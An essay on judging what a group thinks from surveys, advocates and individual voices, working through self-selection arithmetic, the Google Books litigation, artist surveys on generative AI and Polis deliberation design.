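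Some people refuse to take part in polls, and pollsters try to correct the resulting imbalance by weighting some answers more than others. Among the Post's respondents, weighting reduced the share of people aged 50 and over from 54 to 39 percent and raised the share of people under 30 from 15 to 24 percent. Only 76 respondents were under 30, so the results depended heavily on very few young people, as Keeler complained. Weighting by age can't help if, among people of the same age, those who care about the subject answer and the rest hang up.

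Wording can change the result even among the same respondents. In the Post's poll, 9 percent found the team's name offensive, but 17 percent said they would be offended if a non-Native person called them by that word. When interviewers asked 340 of the respondents whether the word was disrespectful of Native Americans, 21 percent said yes. A headline about how many Native Americans mind the word could use any of these three figures.

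A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much people know or care. More than half of the Post's respondents had heard little or nothing about the debate over the name. They could still have had a sincere reaction to it, but on a more technical question, such as how to license training data, many people would make up an answer on the spot. Only 10 percent called the issue very important to them personally, and a count treats mild unease the same as strong opposition.

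Self-selection can greatly distort a survey's results. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, of whom 600 object to style copying and 400 accept it. An open survey goes to all of them. Objectors feel strongly, so 30 percent of them respond, compared with only 5 percent of accepters. The survey receives 180 objections and 20 acceptances, so 90 percent of the responses are objections. A 60 percent majority looks nearly unanimous, even though every answer is honest and no question is biased.

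In general, if p is the true share of objectors, r_o their response rate and r_a the response rate of accepters, then

observed share = p·r_o / (p·r_o + (1 − p)·r_a)

Odds make this easier to see. The true odds of objecting are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Objectors are six times as likely to respond, so the observed odds are 1.5 × 6 = 9, or 90 percent. If objectors were only three times as likely to respond, an observed 90 percent would mean that 75 percent of the group objects. If they were nine times as likely, it would mean the group is evenly split.

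Getting more responses doesn't correct the error if the response rates stay the same. With 200 answers, the usual margin of sampling error around 90 percent is about 4 points, which already excludes the true figure. In a group of 100,000 with the same response rates, 20,000 people would answer and the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, but it would still be centered on the same wrong number. The margin accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. If we know nothing about the 800 members who didn't answer, we can conclude only that between 180 and 980 of the 1,000 object.

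The researchers could correct for this by surveying the silent members, of whom 420 object and 380 accept, so 52.5 percent object. If they drew 100 of the 800 at random and persuaded every one to answer, they would expect a figure close to that. Those 100 answers from reluctant people would be more useful than thousands from eager ones. The researchers could then combine the two groups in proportion to their size, 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 52.5, and get 60 percent.

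By the same formula, self-selection alone could turn 9 percent into 49 in the team-name surveys only if offended people were almost ten times as likely as others to take part, assuming that opinion had not changed and the question had worked identically. Such a large difference seems unlikely, particularly if people had to agree to take part before they knew the subject. The answer scale and the absence of an interviewer probably also contributed to the gap.

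People choose whether to join an organisation, just as they choose whether to answer a survey. Suppose 60 percent of artists object. If 30 percent of objectors and 5 percent of accepters join an artists' association, 90 percent of its members will object. An open survey and a vote of the association's members might therefore give the same result and both overstate objection by 30 points.

### What advocates add and what they leave out

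Mansbridge distinguishes two functions of a representative body, aggregation and deliberation. In aggregation, people with conflicting interests reach a decision, and each interest should have weight in proportion to how many people share it. In deliberation, people work out what the issues are and which policies would be good for whom. Surveys suit aggregation, but for deliberation, one person who raises a consideration nobody else had noticed may be more useful than a precise percentage.

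Advocates are most useful here. An association's lawyer may know that a proposed licence would let a company keep using a work after the artist withdraws it, which few survey respondents would spot. Mansbridge argues that shared experience helps especially where interests are "uncrystallized", meaning people have not yet worked out what they want, as is common with a new technology. Unlike a survey, advocates can also negotiate terms, as the Authors Guild did with Google over the scanning of books. Members who elect their leaders or can stop paying dues also have some influence over what those leaders say on their behalf.

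Sometimes an advocate is a group's only voice. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?* notes that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People spoke for African Americans in the South while the authorities denied them the vote, and that suffrage organisations lobbied legislators long before most American women could vote. Waiting for a fair count of opinion would have left these people without representation.

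An advocate's authority is still open to question. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for others, especially people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She extends this concern to people who only describe a group. In a passage that Saward (2006) quotes in *The Representative Claim*, she argues that speaking about others, like speaking for them, means representing their needs, their situation "and in fact, who they are". A model that tells a user what artists want is therefore representing artists, even if nobody appointed it as their spokesperson.

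Saward treats representation as a claim that people can accept or reject. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is related to a referent. For example, an artists' association (the maker) might present its president (the subject) to a parliamentary committee (the audience) as the voice of creators whose livelihoods are under threat (the object). The referent is the actual artists, including those who feel no threat. Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is only a picture of Rembrandt. In these terms, a false consensus arises when someone mistakes the object for the referent, taking a portrayal of the group as the group itself.

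People can object to the way an advocate portrays them. Saward calls this "reading back", as when someone asks, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward later argues in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent a group gains democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. A practical test for advocates is therefore whether the members have heard the claim and how they responded. Silence proves little if they never heard it. This test is especially hard to apply to a chatbot, because an artist doesn't see what it tells a stranger about artists and has no chance to object.

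Some people become representatives without claiming to represent anyone. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others keep treating as spokespersons despite their protests. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone treats as speaking for all Black people. A model puts an illustrator in the same position if it cites her essay about her own feelings as the view of illustrators.

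Even a spokesperson who shares the group's background can't speak for all of it. Mansbridge supports having members of disadvantaged groups as representatives in some circumstances, but she thinks the greatest drawback is "essentialism", the assumption that all members share one identity and therefore common interests. It leads people to treat a minority's interests as the same as those of the group's dominant members, without realising that the minority exists. She gives the example of feminist organisations that appealed to "sisterhood" but described it mainly through the concerns of white middle-class women. Her remedy is to have several representatives who differ from one another. She argues that Congress represented African Americans better with both William Gray, who did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, and George Crockett, who condemned the State Department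 for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa, than it would have with only one of them. She also warns that a shared background can lull voters into assuming that someone is looking after their interests. That danger is probably greater with unelected advocates, because voters can at least remove the elected legislators she discusses.

In *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, Strolovitch studies what advocacy organisations neglect. In 2000 she surveyed 286 American organisations that represented groups such as women, racial minorities and low-income people, and she also interviewed officers at 40 organisations. She asked how active each organisation was on issues that affected different parts of its constituency. For women's organisations, she used violence against women as an issue that concerns all women, affirmative action in higher education as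 one that mostly affects the college-educated, and welfare reform as one that affects women on low incomes.

A large majority of the organisations were significantly less active on issues affecting a disadvantaged subgroup than on those affecting an advantaged one, even when the disadvantaged subgroup's issue affected more people. Officers often assumed that another organisation would handle such issues, or that their other work would eventually benefit the disadvantaged subgroup too. Of 66 economic justice organisations, only eight had done anything about public funding for reproductive health services, which is very important to low-income women, and the director of one said his organisation only signed on to "other people's stuff".

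Strolovitch measured activity, so her results don't show that these organisations misreported their members' views. But anyone who infers a group's priorities from its advocates' campaigns will underestimate the concerns of its neglected subgroups. An artists' association, for example, might fight for well-known illustrators' fees and say nothing about hobbyists, or about members who use image generators in their own work and would find the campaign awkward. Strolovitch also found that the bias was unintentional and that some organisations work against it by reserving places on staff and boards for members of neglected subgroups, keeping close ties with local groups, and using special decision rules to put those subgroups' issues on the agenda.

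### What to ask, and what to do when sources conflict

Once the decision has settled who belongs to the group, each kind of source calls for different questions.

| Source | What to ask | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Who could have taken part, and how many did? What exactly did they read or hear? Had they thought about the matter before? How much do they care? | How many members hold each view |
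| Advocate | Who belongs, and who pays? Did members vote on this position, and how did the vote split? Which members or issues does the campaign leave out? | Reasons, likely consequences, and terms that organised members might accept |
| Individual member | Is she speaking only for herself? Which part of the group does she know? Who among her colleagues disagrees? | That someone holds the view, and why |

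When a survey and an advocate disagree, the first thing to check is whether they describe the same people. An association may be right about professionals and a poll right about everyone who paints. The next is whether they address the same question, since "the name harms us" and "the name doesn't bother me" can both be true of one group. If the people and the question match, the response-rate formula shows how strong the self-selection would have to be to produce the gap. A ratio of two or three is plausible, but a ratio of ten needs further explanation.

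If the surveys still conflict, an AI system should not average them. The average of 9 and 49 percent is 29 percent, which no survey found and no theory predicts. An honest answer about the team's name would give both results with their dates and methods, add the 67 percent among people heavily involved in tribal cultures, and say that the leading Native organisations opposed the name. Where only an advocate's statement exists, the answer can report what the organisation wants and say that nobody knows how many members agree.

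How much of this matters depends on how someone will use the answer. A legislator choosing one rule for everybody needs the best available count of the group's views, and the arguments. Someone weighing a claim of serious harm shouldn't dismiss it because most of the group feels unharmed.

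## A worked case: artists, authors and the copying of their work

Authors and Google spent ten years in court over the scanning of books, and much of the argument was about who could speak for authors. An association claimed that it could, Google paid for a survey that suggested otherwise, and academics protested that nobody had asked them. The evidence on artists and generative AI (systems that produce images, text or music on request) is more recent and more limited, but it raises many of the same problems.

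### The Authors Guild and its critics

In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of large research libraries without asking the copyright owners. Users could search the full text, and for many books Google displayed "snippets" of about an eighth of a page around the search term, with links for buying or borrowing the book. In 2005 the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, and several individual authors brought a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. The outcome binds every member of the class who doesn't opt out, so a judge must first decide whether the plaintiffs will "fairly and adequately protect the interests of the class".

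The two sides agreed on a settlement in 2008 and revised it in 2009. Google would have sold access to whole books online and paid 63 percent of the revenue to authors and publishers. It could have displayed out-of-print books without asking, unless the owner told it to stop. The judge rejected the deal in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc* (Chin, 2011). His reasons included that it went far beyond the snippets the lawsuit was about, and that the plaintiffs had not adequately represented some members of the class, including academic authors, foreign authors and owners who would never come forward.

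Chin had received about 500 submissions on the settlement, the vast majority of them objections, but the objectors wanted different things. Many academic authors wanted free access to "orphan" books, whose owners nobody can find. A British author wrote that he didn't want his books digitized at all. A woman from Texas explained that Google would treat her late grandfather's self-published memoir as an orphan, although his family knew who owned it. "Authors opposed the settlement" would be a fair summary of the submissions, but it leaves out that some of these authors wanted more access and others less.

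The plaintiffs then returned to their original complaint about scanning and snippets. In 2012 Chin certified a class of American authors whose scanned books had been promptly registered for copyright. Its representatives were the baseball memoirist Jim Bouton, the children's author Betty Miles and the nonfiction writer Joseph Goulden. Miles testified that she knew a great many academics and that, whatever kind of book authors write, "they are all concerned about their copyright". In *GBS*, an April 2012 post on the blog Laboratorium, the law professor James Grimmelmann called this an unwarranted assertion that misdescribed the views of many scholars.

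Google appealed, and a group of academics supported it. Samuelson, Hansen and Urban (2012), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Academic Authors in Support of Defendant-Appellant and Reversal*, argued that a win for the plaintiffs would harm academic authors, who want people to find their books and who use Google Books in their own research. They also argued that academics made up a large part of the class. The United States had 1,756,000 jobs for college teachers and only 145,900 for writers and authors. In three of the partner libraries, 93 percent of the books were nonfiction and 78 percent of those were for scholars, or about 73 percent of the total. Neither figure shows how many class members were academics, because many college teachers have never published a book and one scholar can write many.

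The academics admitted that they could speak only for themselves, but believed their views were typical of their profession. In a joint brief, the Dramatists Guild and several other organisations, including the Text and Academic Authors Association, called the signers unrepresentative of academics and suspected that they would think differently without tenure (Dramatists Guild, 2013). The American Society of Journalists and Authors (2013) added that a tenured professor may be content to give her work away while a junior colleague hopes that royalties will cover the down payment on a house. The academics, who had objected to three people speaking for all authors, thus faced a similar objection themselves. Any subgroup can have this problem, so dividing "authors" into academics and the rest doesn't remove the need to check for disagreement within each part.

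Organisations also changed sides as the question changed. The journalists' society objected to the Guild's settlement in a joint filing with the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (2010), but in 2013 it defended the Guild's class. These positions are consistent, since an organisation can dislike a deal and still want the lawsuit to continue. The academics, as Laboratorium noted, included both vocal opponents and vocal supporters of the settlement, who now agreed that the lawsuit didn't represent them. A record of whether an organisation was for or against the Guild would therefore be misleading unless it included the question the organisation was answering.

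### The disputed author survey

Google spent $100,000 on a survey meant to show that the plaintiffs' views differed from those of other authors. Its expert, Hal Poret, drew his sample from a list of 142,000 published American authors. The survey firm telephoned or emailed roughly 15,000 of them, and 880, or about 6 percent, answered. The main question was whether they approved of or objected to Google scanning their books so that people could search them and see short excerpts.

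According to Google's *Brief for Appellant* (2012), 58 percent of respondents approved, 15 percent objected and 27 percent did neither. Forty-five percent had seen or expected more demand for their books, and 4 percent expected less. Only 19 percent said they benefited financially, while 8 percent said they did not. At least 39 percent therefore approved without reporting any financial benefit, so for many respondents approval was separate from financial interest.

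The plaintiffs objected that the survey had a low response rate and that its questions were leading and incomplete. The interviewers hadn't told authors that Google was scanning without permission or payment, or that a lawsuit was under way in which they might recover damages. Some respondents misunderstood the project. Several thought it covered only books out of copyright, others thought Google paid royalties, and a few compared it to a Kindle. In its *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2013), Google answered that the plaintiffs had received all the data and questioned Poret under oath, and that Chin had never found the survey misleading. It also argued that the results only confirmed the common-sense view that authors benefit when readers can find their books.

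The low response rate probably doesn't explain why more authors approved than objected. If authors were evenly split, approvers must have been almost four times as likely to respond as objectors (58 divided by 15 is 3.9). It is hard to see why people who like a search tool would be so much keener to respond than people who think a company has taken their work.

The misunderstandings are more damaging, because no reweighting can correct them. An author who believes that Google pays her has approved of something that doesn't exist. The court's *Joint Appendix* (2012) contains a guide for judges by Shari Seidman Diamond, a professor of law and psychology, which the plaintiffs had filed as an exhibit. She tells judges to check, among other things, who controlled a survey's design, whether too many people failed to respond, and whether the survey reduced guessing with filter questions, which establish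 whether people know enough to have a view before they are asked for it. Poret did ask authors what they understood Google Books to be, which revealed the confusion, but the headline figure still includes the confused respondents.

Chin gave the survey no weight for a different reason. Poret hadn't asked whether authors wanted to take part in the lawsuit, and an author who approved of the scanning might still accept damages for it. The plaintiffs were seeking $750 per book. Google conceded that many authors might welcome receiving the money while Google Books continued unchanged, but pointed out that the plaintiffs weren't asking for that. Bouton, Miles and Goulden had all testified that they wanted the court to shut down the snippets, though Bouton wanted this only if it was necessary to stop copyright violations.

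Chin also required much less than agreement to certify the class. It was enough that the plaintiffs would be forceful advocates and that a substantial portion of the class would probably agree with them. A thousand repetitions of "authors sue Google" in a model's training text therefore show that a court allowed three people to sue for the rest, but not what the rest thought.

In July 2013 a federal appeals court cancelled the certification so that Chin could rule first on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild Inc., et al. v. Google Inc* (2013), the judges explained that his ruling might make the argument about the class unnecessary. They also wrote that Google's claim about unrepresentative plaintiffs "may carry some force" and called the survey "controverted", but they did not decide the claim. Chin found for Google on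 fair use later that year, and the appeals court upheld his decision in October 2015, as The Legal Genealogist's *Google wins over Authors Guild* reported. The courts therefore never finally settled whether the plaintiffs had represented authors.

Authors still disagreed after the ruling. When the Guild's president accused Google of stealing the work of millions of authors, Authors Alliance, another authors' organisation, called the search tool a boon in *Begging To Differ With Authors Guild About Google Book Search* (2016).

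### Who should have to opt out

Both sides in the Google Books case told authors who disagreed with them to opt out. The plaintiffs told authors who liked Google Books to opt out of the class, while Google told those who disliked it to ask for their books to be removed from snippet view. Grimmelmann observed on Laboratorium that some authors have to opt out either way, and that neither default is entirely satisfying.

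The case for requiring permission before copying rests on who acted first. Chin thought it incongruous to expect copyright owners to come forward when Google had copied their books without asking. Some owners would never hear about the settlement, and their silence would have given Google a licence to use their books in the future. They would have lost more than silent members of an ordinary class action, who give up only a claim for past damage.

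Google replied that removal was little burden for authors and that none of the named plaintiffs had requested it. Miles explained that she objected to the principle of copying all books, and that her own weren't the problem. Samuelson and colleagues had the opposite problem with opting out of the lawsuit, because an academic who left the class would still lose the search tool if the plaintiffs won an order against Google Books. Neither Miles nor the academics could get what they wanted by opting out, because both cared about what happened to everyone's books.

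An opt-out settles a disagreement only when each person's choice can be carried out separately. Google can leave out one author's novel and keep another's, but a nearly complete index of the world's books would exist for every author, including those who object to it. Google's lawyers compared the situation to an earlier lawsuit over noise from Chicago's O'Hare Airport, in which some nearby homeowners suffered from the flights while others stood to gain from them because they hoped to sell to businesses. Exempting individual homeowners could not have satisfied both groups.

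An AI agent assembling an image collection can therefore ask each painter and include only the work of those who agree, but an agent advising on a law that applies to all painters can't avoid their disagreement.

Opt-out numbers are also poor evidence of opinion. Some 6,800 class members opted out of the Google settlement. The plaintiffs, arguing that there were few objections, estimated the class at hundreds of thousands or even millions. In a class of 500,000, 6,800 would be 1.4 percent. Yet 15 percent of the authors in Google's own survey objected to the snippets, a much milder use of their books than the sale of whole copies. The populations and the questions differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, most people who object to something never fill in a form about it, and many never learn that there is one. Staying in a class action also doesn't mean that an author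 endorses it.

The issue has come back with generative AI. Geman and Nelson (2025) represented a class led by three authors who had sued Anthropic, and submitted the *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* to a California court. A month later, other plaintiffs filed a *Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025) against Google over its generative AI. Once again a few people are suing on behalf of many, and whether they win or lose will be little evidence of how many of the others agree with them.

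### What artists have told researchers about generative AI

The strongest recent figures on artists' attitudes come from *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a survey of 378 professional visual artists conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine percent disliked generative AI, and 92 percent of all respondents disliked it strongly. Eighty-five percent never used it in their work, and 88 percent never used it to make images. Four in five believed they were competing with it, and 90 percent thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

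Jiang, a professional illustrator and researcher, found most of the participants through his own contacts. Thirty-five came through flyers at an artists' convention or through artists he trusted to pass the survey on. The other 343 came through a form that he asked artists in his network to share on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. They had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link. That check kept out impostors but did not make the sample representative. Of the 372 who gave a location, 218 lived in the United States and only a handful in Asia. About two thirds of those who answered the question identified as LGBTQ+.

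Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They advertised the survey as a study of effects on the workplace, which they say may have attracted people with strong or negative views and put off those who felt neutral or positive. They also warn that most participants came from North America and Europe, and they don't claim to describe all professional visual artists. Their sympathies are clear, since they urge other researchers to support artists who refuse to use the technology. But they make a good point that a study of how artists *use* AI will tend to be biased the other way, because it will miss the technology's fiercest critics.

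Recruitment could have distorted the survey's figure for AI use much more than its figure for dislike of AI. Suppose artists who dislike generative AI were ten times as likely to end up in the sample as those who don't. The true share who dislike it would then be 91 percent instead of 99. But if artists who never use AI at work were ten times as likely to take part as those who do, the true share of non-users would be 36 percent instead of 85. Even if they were only five times as likely, it would be 53 percent. Such ratios are possible in a survey that spreads from friend to friend, especially where using AI carries a stigma. One participant wrote that art directors blacklist illustrators they catch with AI art. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that dislike is widespread among professionals like these, but weak evidence about how many use the tools.

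Other artists have defended generative AI. In September 2023 Creative Commons, the organisation that created the licences of that name for sharing work freely, published *An Open Letter from Artists Using Generative AI*, signed by more than 70 artists. They described themselves as professionals who had used such tools for years, and said that the tools made art accessible to people who lacked money or connections or had disabilities. The letter grew out of conversations with a small group, and anyone who agreed with it could sign through an online form. It was written for the United States Congress, where a forum on AI was about to hear from technology companies, film studios and screenwriters but from no artist who used generative AI.

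A letter like this can't show how common a view is, because only people who agree with it sign it. The same is true of letters against AI. The signatures do prove that some artists welcome the technology, and the published comments give their reasons. One writer, Elizabeth Ann West, said that AI let her earn a living wage again despite health problems that had made writing almost impossible. Creative Commons concluded only that "artists are not homogenous" and acknowledged that many have significant concerns.

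A small Australian survey asked more precise questions than either of these. *Answering the AI Question* reports 36 responses that the legal centre Arts Law and the National Association for the Visual Arts collected in July 2023, 86 percent of them from visual artists. Almost 40 percent used AI tools in their creative process. Sixty-four percent said that companies shouldn't train AI on copyright material without permission, 75 percent wanted payment for creators and 67 percent wanted credit. With 36 people, one answer changes a result by almost three percentage points, and the organisers were advocates preparing submissions to the government. We can therefore learn almost nothing about Australian artists in general from these percentages, but the survey shows how differently the same people can answer related questions.

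| Source and sponsor | Who counted as a member | How they took part | What they had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement filings, 2008–10, described by Chin | Owners of American copyrights in the affected works | Any class member could write to the court or opt out | Whether to accept the settlement | About 500 submissions, mostly objections; some 6,800 opted out |
| Author survey, 2012, paid for by Google | Published authors in the United States | Random selection from a list; 880 of about 15,000 responded | Approve of or object to scanning for search and short excerpts | 58% approved, 15% objected |
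| Open letter, 2023, published by Creative Commons | Artists who use generative AI | A small first group, then an open form | Whether to sign | More than 70 signed |
| Creators' survey, 2023, by Arts Law and a visual artists' association | Australian creators | Recruitment not described; 36 responses | Use, permission, payment and credit | Almost 40% used AI; 64% wanted permission, 75% payment |
| Workplace survey, 2025–26, by Jiang and colleagues, university researchers | Anyone who called themselves a professional visual artist or had earned any income from visual art | One researcher's contacts and social media; 378 took part | Attitude to generative AI and use at work | 99% disliked it, 85% never used it |

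No two rows in the table share both a population and a question, so combining them into one percentage would not make sense.

### Dislike, use, consent and payment

Artists' answers can vary independently on four questions that people often treat as one: whether they dislike generative AI, whether they use it, whether they consent to companies training it on their work, and whether they want payment if companies do. Someone who hears that 99 percent dislike it may assume the answers to the other three.

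Some artists use generative AI despite disliking it, most visibly at work. Jiang and colleagues found that participants who had used generative AI often did so because an employer or client pushed them to. One said that her company encouraged it so strongly that it felt mandatory. Other participants avoided image generators but used a text model to transcribe meetings or suggest marketing keywords. An AI company that counted all these people as users and presented their use as approval would report the opposite of what they think.

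Using an AI tool also does not imply *consent* to training. One illustrator in the same study tried the image generator Midjourney but stopped after learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission, not out of a general dislike of the tool. On the Creative Commons page, an artist who signs as JosephC wants pioneers to be free to use the new medium, but also asks people to respect artists who want only certain people to use their work.

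Objecting to training without permission is also different from refusing permission. In the Australian survey, 64 percent objected to training without permission, but nobody asked them how they would respond if a company requested it. Some would presumably refuse and others agree, perhaps for a fee. Arts Law also asked whether the benefits of AI justified a new copyright exception that would allow training without permission. On that question, 23 people (64 percent) said no, 5 (14 percent) said yes, and 8 (22 percent) were unsure or gave another answer.

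Even in the tiny Australian sample, support for payment differed from support for asking permission. Twenty-seven of the 36 respondents wanted payment for creators, but only 23 wanted a rule that companies must ask first, so at least four wanted payment without supporting that rule. About 14 used AI, so if everyone answered both questions, at least five AI users wanted payment for the creators whose work had trained it (27 + 14 − 36 = 5). One artist wanted no payment, provided that companies were open about how they made the work, reasoning that artists have always taken inspiration from one another. Another thought that companies should pay creators highly and also face fines.

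Jiang and colleagues included no section on consent or payment, so their 99 percent figure doesn't measure views on either. None of these surveys asked artists whether they mind others imitating their style, so they provide no figure for a model to cite when someone asks about style copying. Training on a painting is a different act from producing a new picture in its style. A painter might license her catalogue for training and still hate to see imitations, or she might enjoy the imitations but want a fee for the training.

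The Google Books figures don't apply to AI training either. The 58 percent who approved in 2012 had heard about a search tool that showed short excerpts and helped readers find the book. Most of the artists in the 2026 study regarded generative AI as a competitor. An author could easily welcome the search tool and oppose generative AI, and the 2012 survey took place years before authors had to take a position on AI training.

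### What a model can say about artists

A model may say that 99 percent of the 378 professional visual artists in one survey disliked generative AI, and that these artists were mostly in North America and Europe and largely recruited through one illustrator's contacts. It may add that most professionals of this kind probably dislike the technology, because recruitment would have to be extremely unbalanced to produce that result from a mostly favourable group. It may also say that some professional artists use generative AI gladly and have campaigned for it.

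"Ninety-nine percent of artists dislike AI" goes too far because it extends the result to hobbyists, musicians, writers and most countries. "Artists don't use AI" is worse, since moderate selection bias could account for much of that result and the small Australian survey suggests the opposite. "Artists refuse to let companies train on their work" and "artists would agree if someone paid them" both concern questions that weren't in the larger survey, and 36 Australians can't answer them for everyone else.

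A model should also be careful with the phrase "Artists are divided over AI". It is literally true, but many readers will take it to mean a roughly even split, and nothing here supports that. Comparing 70 signatures with 378 questionnaires doesn't give a ratio of supporters to opponents, because neither number came from counting a population. On attitudes, a model should report a probable large majority and a real minority of unknown size. On permission and payment, it can say that the artists who answered one small survey mostly wanted both, and that the survey doesn't show how the profession as a whole divides.

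A model's answer about authors and Google Books can state that the Authors Guild sued, that academic authors and others disputed its right to speak for them, and that 58 percent of respondents approved of the scanning in a survey that Google commissioned and the plaintiffs contested. The answer can't state that authors opposed Google Books, although the lawsuit's name suggests they did. An answer that says they supported it has to mention who paid for the survey and how some respondents misunderstood the question.

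## Asking people without steering them toward agreement

Google's survey drew authors at random from a list, but some of those who approved of the book scanning had misunderstood it. Random sampling doesn't correct the errors that a bad question causes. Preference elicitation (any procedure for finding out what people want) can also make a divided group look united if it uses vague wording, offers a narrow choice of answers, or removes awkward statements.

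### Principles and cases

Suppose a researcher asks 100 artists whether AI companies should treat artists fairly, and nearly all say yes. She then asks whether a model should draw a birthday card in a living illustrator's style for a user who won't sell it. Now 45 say yes and 55 say no, and both groups think their answer is the fair one. A developer who trains a model to "treat artists fairly" could claim near-unanimous support, even though the artists disagree about whether it should draw the card.

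*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the principles in AI constitutions are often too vague to follow, or conflict with each other. A principle of choosing whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run" can conflict with one about respecting people's privacy and independence. Many people would endorse both and still disagree about which should take priority, so whoever applies the principles has to decide for them.

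*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) suggests measuring how much a text leaves open by applying the same principles to the same cases with different methods. For instance, researchers ask a language model to judge each case using the whole text, and separately count one vote per principle. If the two methods give the same answer in only 70 percent of cases, the wording leaves the other 30 percent open.

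*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) addresses this problem by asking people about concrete cases as well as principles. Cases can also reveal agreement that is missed when people are asked only about principles, because two artists who choose opposite principles may decide the same cases alike for different reasons. The most useful cases change one detail at a time. If the user sells the card, or the illustrator died a century ago, some of the 55 will change their answer, which shows the researcher what their objection depends on.

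### Answers that are too alike

As Wu and Bodhwani note, respondents can't select a view that never appears among the options. In preference training, a language model usually writes the answers that annotators compare, so the views it tends to express limit what they can choose. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this limitation is.

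The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests from a pool of 60 and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers had selected three of the answers to cover one of two scales from the World Values Survey, with one answer at each pole and one balanced answer. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The fourth answer was the default reply of the model Llama 3.3 70B.

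People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the replies on the two scales. In English, almost all of each model's replies fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, and only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, at least one was traditional 15 percent of the time and at least one was a survival answer 30 percent of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values.

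The remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which each answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model for all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60 percent for traditional answers and 53 percent for survival answers, although the instruction mentioned neither.

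They also tested whether the more varied answers helped models learn. A GPT-4o judge picked whichever answer best fitted a target value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained models on its picks. When the judge chose among ordinary answers, even ones from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals on that value only about as often as chance. When it chose among the more varied answers from one model, they did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The experiment shows that narrow options prevent learning, but it doesn't show whether people would like the resulting models, because the judge chose in their place.

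Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question. Annotators also explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons.

Even at 60 percent coverage, the method leaves four sets in ten without a traditional answer. The two scales also leave out many disagreements, such as whether artists want credit or money. A researcher can find missing options by asking open questions first, as Zhang and colleagues did in a pilot with about 200 people per country. Participants who disliked all the prepared answers could describe a better one.

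### Who writes the statements, and who removes them

Polis lets participants write their own statements instead of choosing from a fixed list, and others vote agree, disagree or pass on each one. The person or organisation running the conversation still writes the first statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) say in *Polis* that these "seed" statements help set the tenor of the conversation, and Polis' *Seed Comments* recommends covering both sides of the issue. If every seed about AI art concerns payment, participants may never think to raise credit or consent.

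In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations, which had a median of 23 seed statements written by organizers. People disagreed in 29 percent of their votes on seed statements and 17 percent of their votes on participants' statements. Seeing many agreeable statements may lead participants to write agreeable ones themselves, but Gelauff's data can't show whether this happens.

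Polis also influences which statements people see by giving each one a weight that sets its chance of being shown next. One factor in the weight is (A + 1) / (S + 2), where A is the number of agree votes and S the number of all votes, and the software squares the result. If ten people have all agreed with one statement and ten have all disagreed with another, the factors are 11/12 and 1/12. After squaring, the first statement gets 121 times the weight of the second, other things being equal. An opinion that early participants reject may therefore rarely be shown to later participants who share it. Gelauff notes that a bug disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026. Comparing conversations from before and during that period might show how much the weighting matters.

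In Gelauff's data, moderators rejected about 45 percent of the statements that participants submitted, although the share was lower in a typical conversation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, guidance from the organisation behind Polis, tells moderators to reject duplicates and split statements that contain two ideas. It gives "We need better traffic management" and "Traffic management has been really bad" as an example of duplicates. But someone could want better management without thinking the present kind is bad, and rejecting the complaint leaves only the milder wording. The organisation's *Extremism* advises against removing views merely because they seem extreme.

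Some evidence suggests that moderators don't mainly remove statements people oppose. Gelauff compared rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with others in the same conversation. The rejected statements drew fewer agreements, mostly because more people passed on them, and disagreement wasn't clearly higher. Nobody can make that comparison for statements rejected before anyone voted. People don't learn that a moderator has rejected their statement, but the exported data include rejected statements, so outsiders can read them.

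### What a pass means

People may press the "Pass / Unsure" button in Polis because they have no opinion, don't understand the statement, think the answer depends on the circumstances, or are tired. Suppose 40 illustrators vote on "Style copying is fine if the artist gets credit", and 20 agree, 5 disagree and 15 pass. Reporting that "only 5 of 40 objected" counts the passes as agreement. The agreement rate is 80 percent if the passes are left out and 50 percent if all 40 voters are included.

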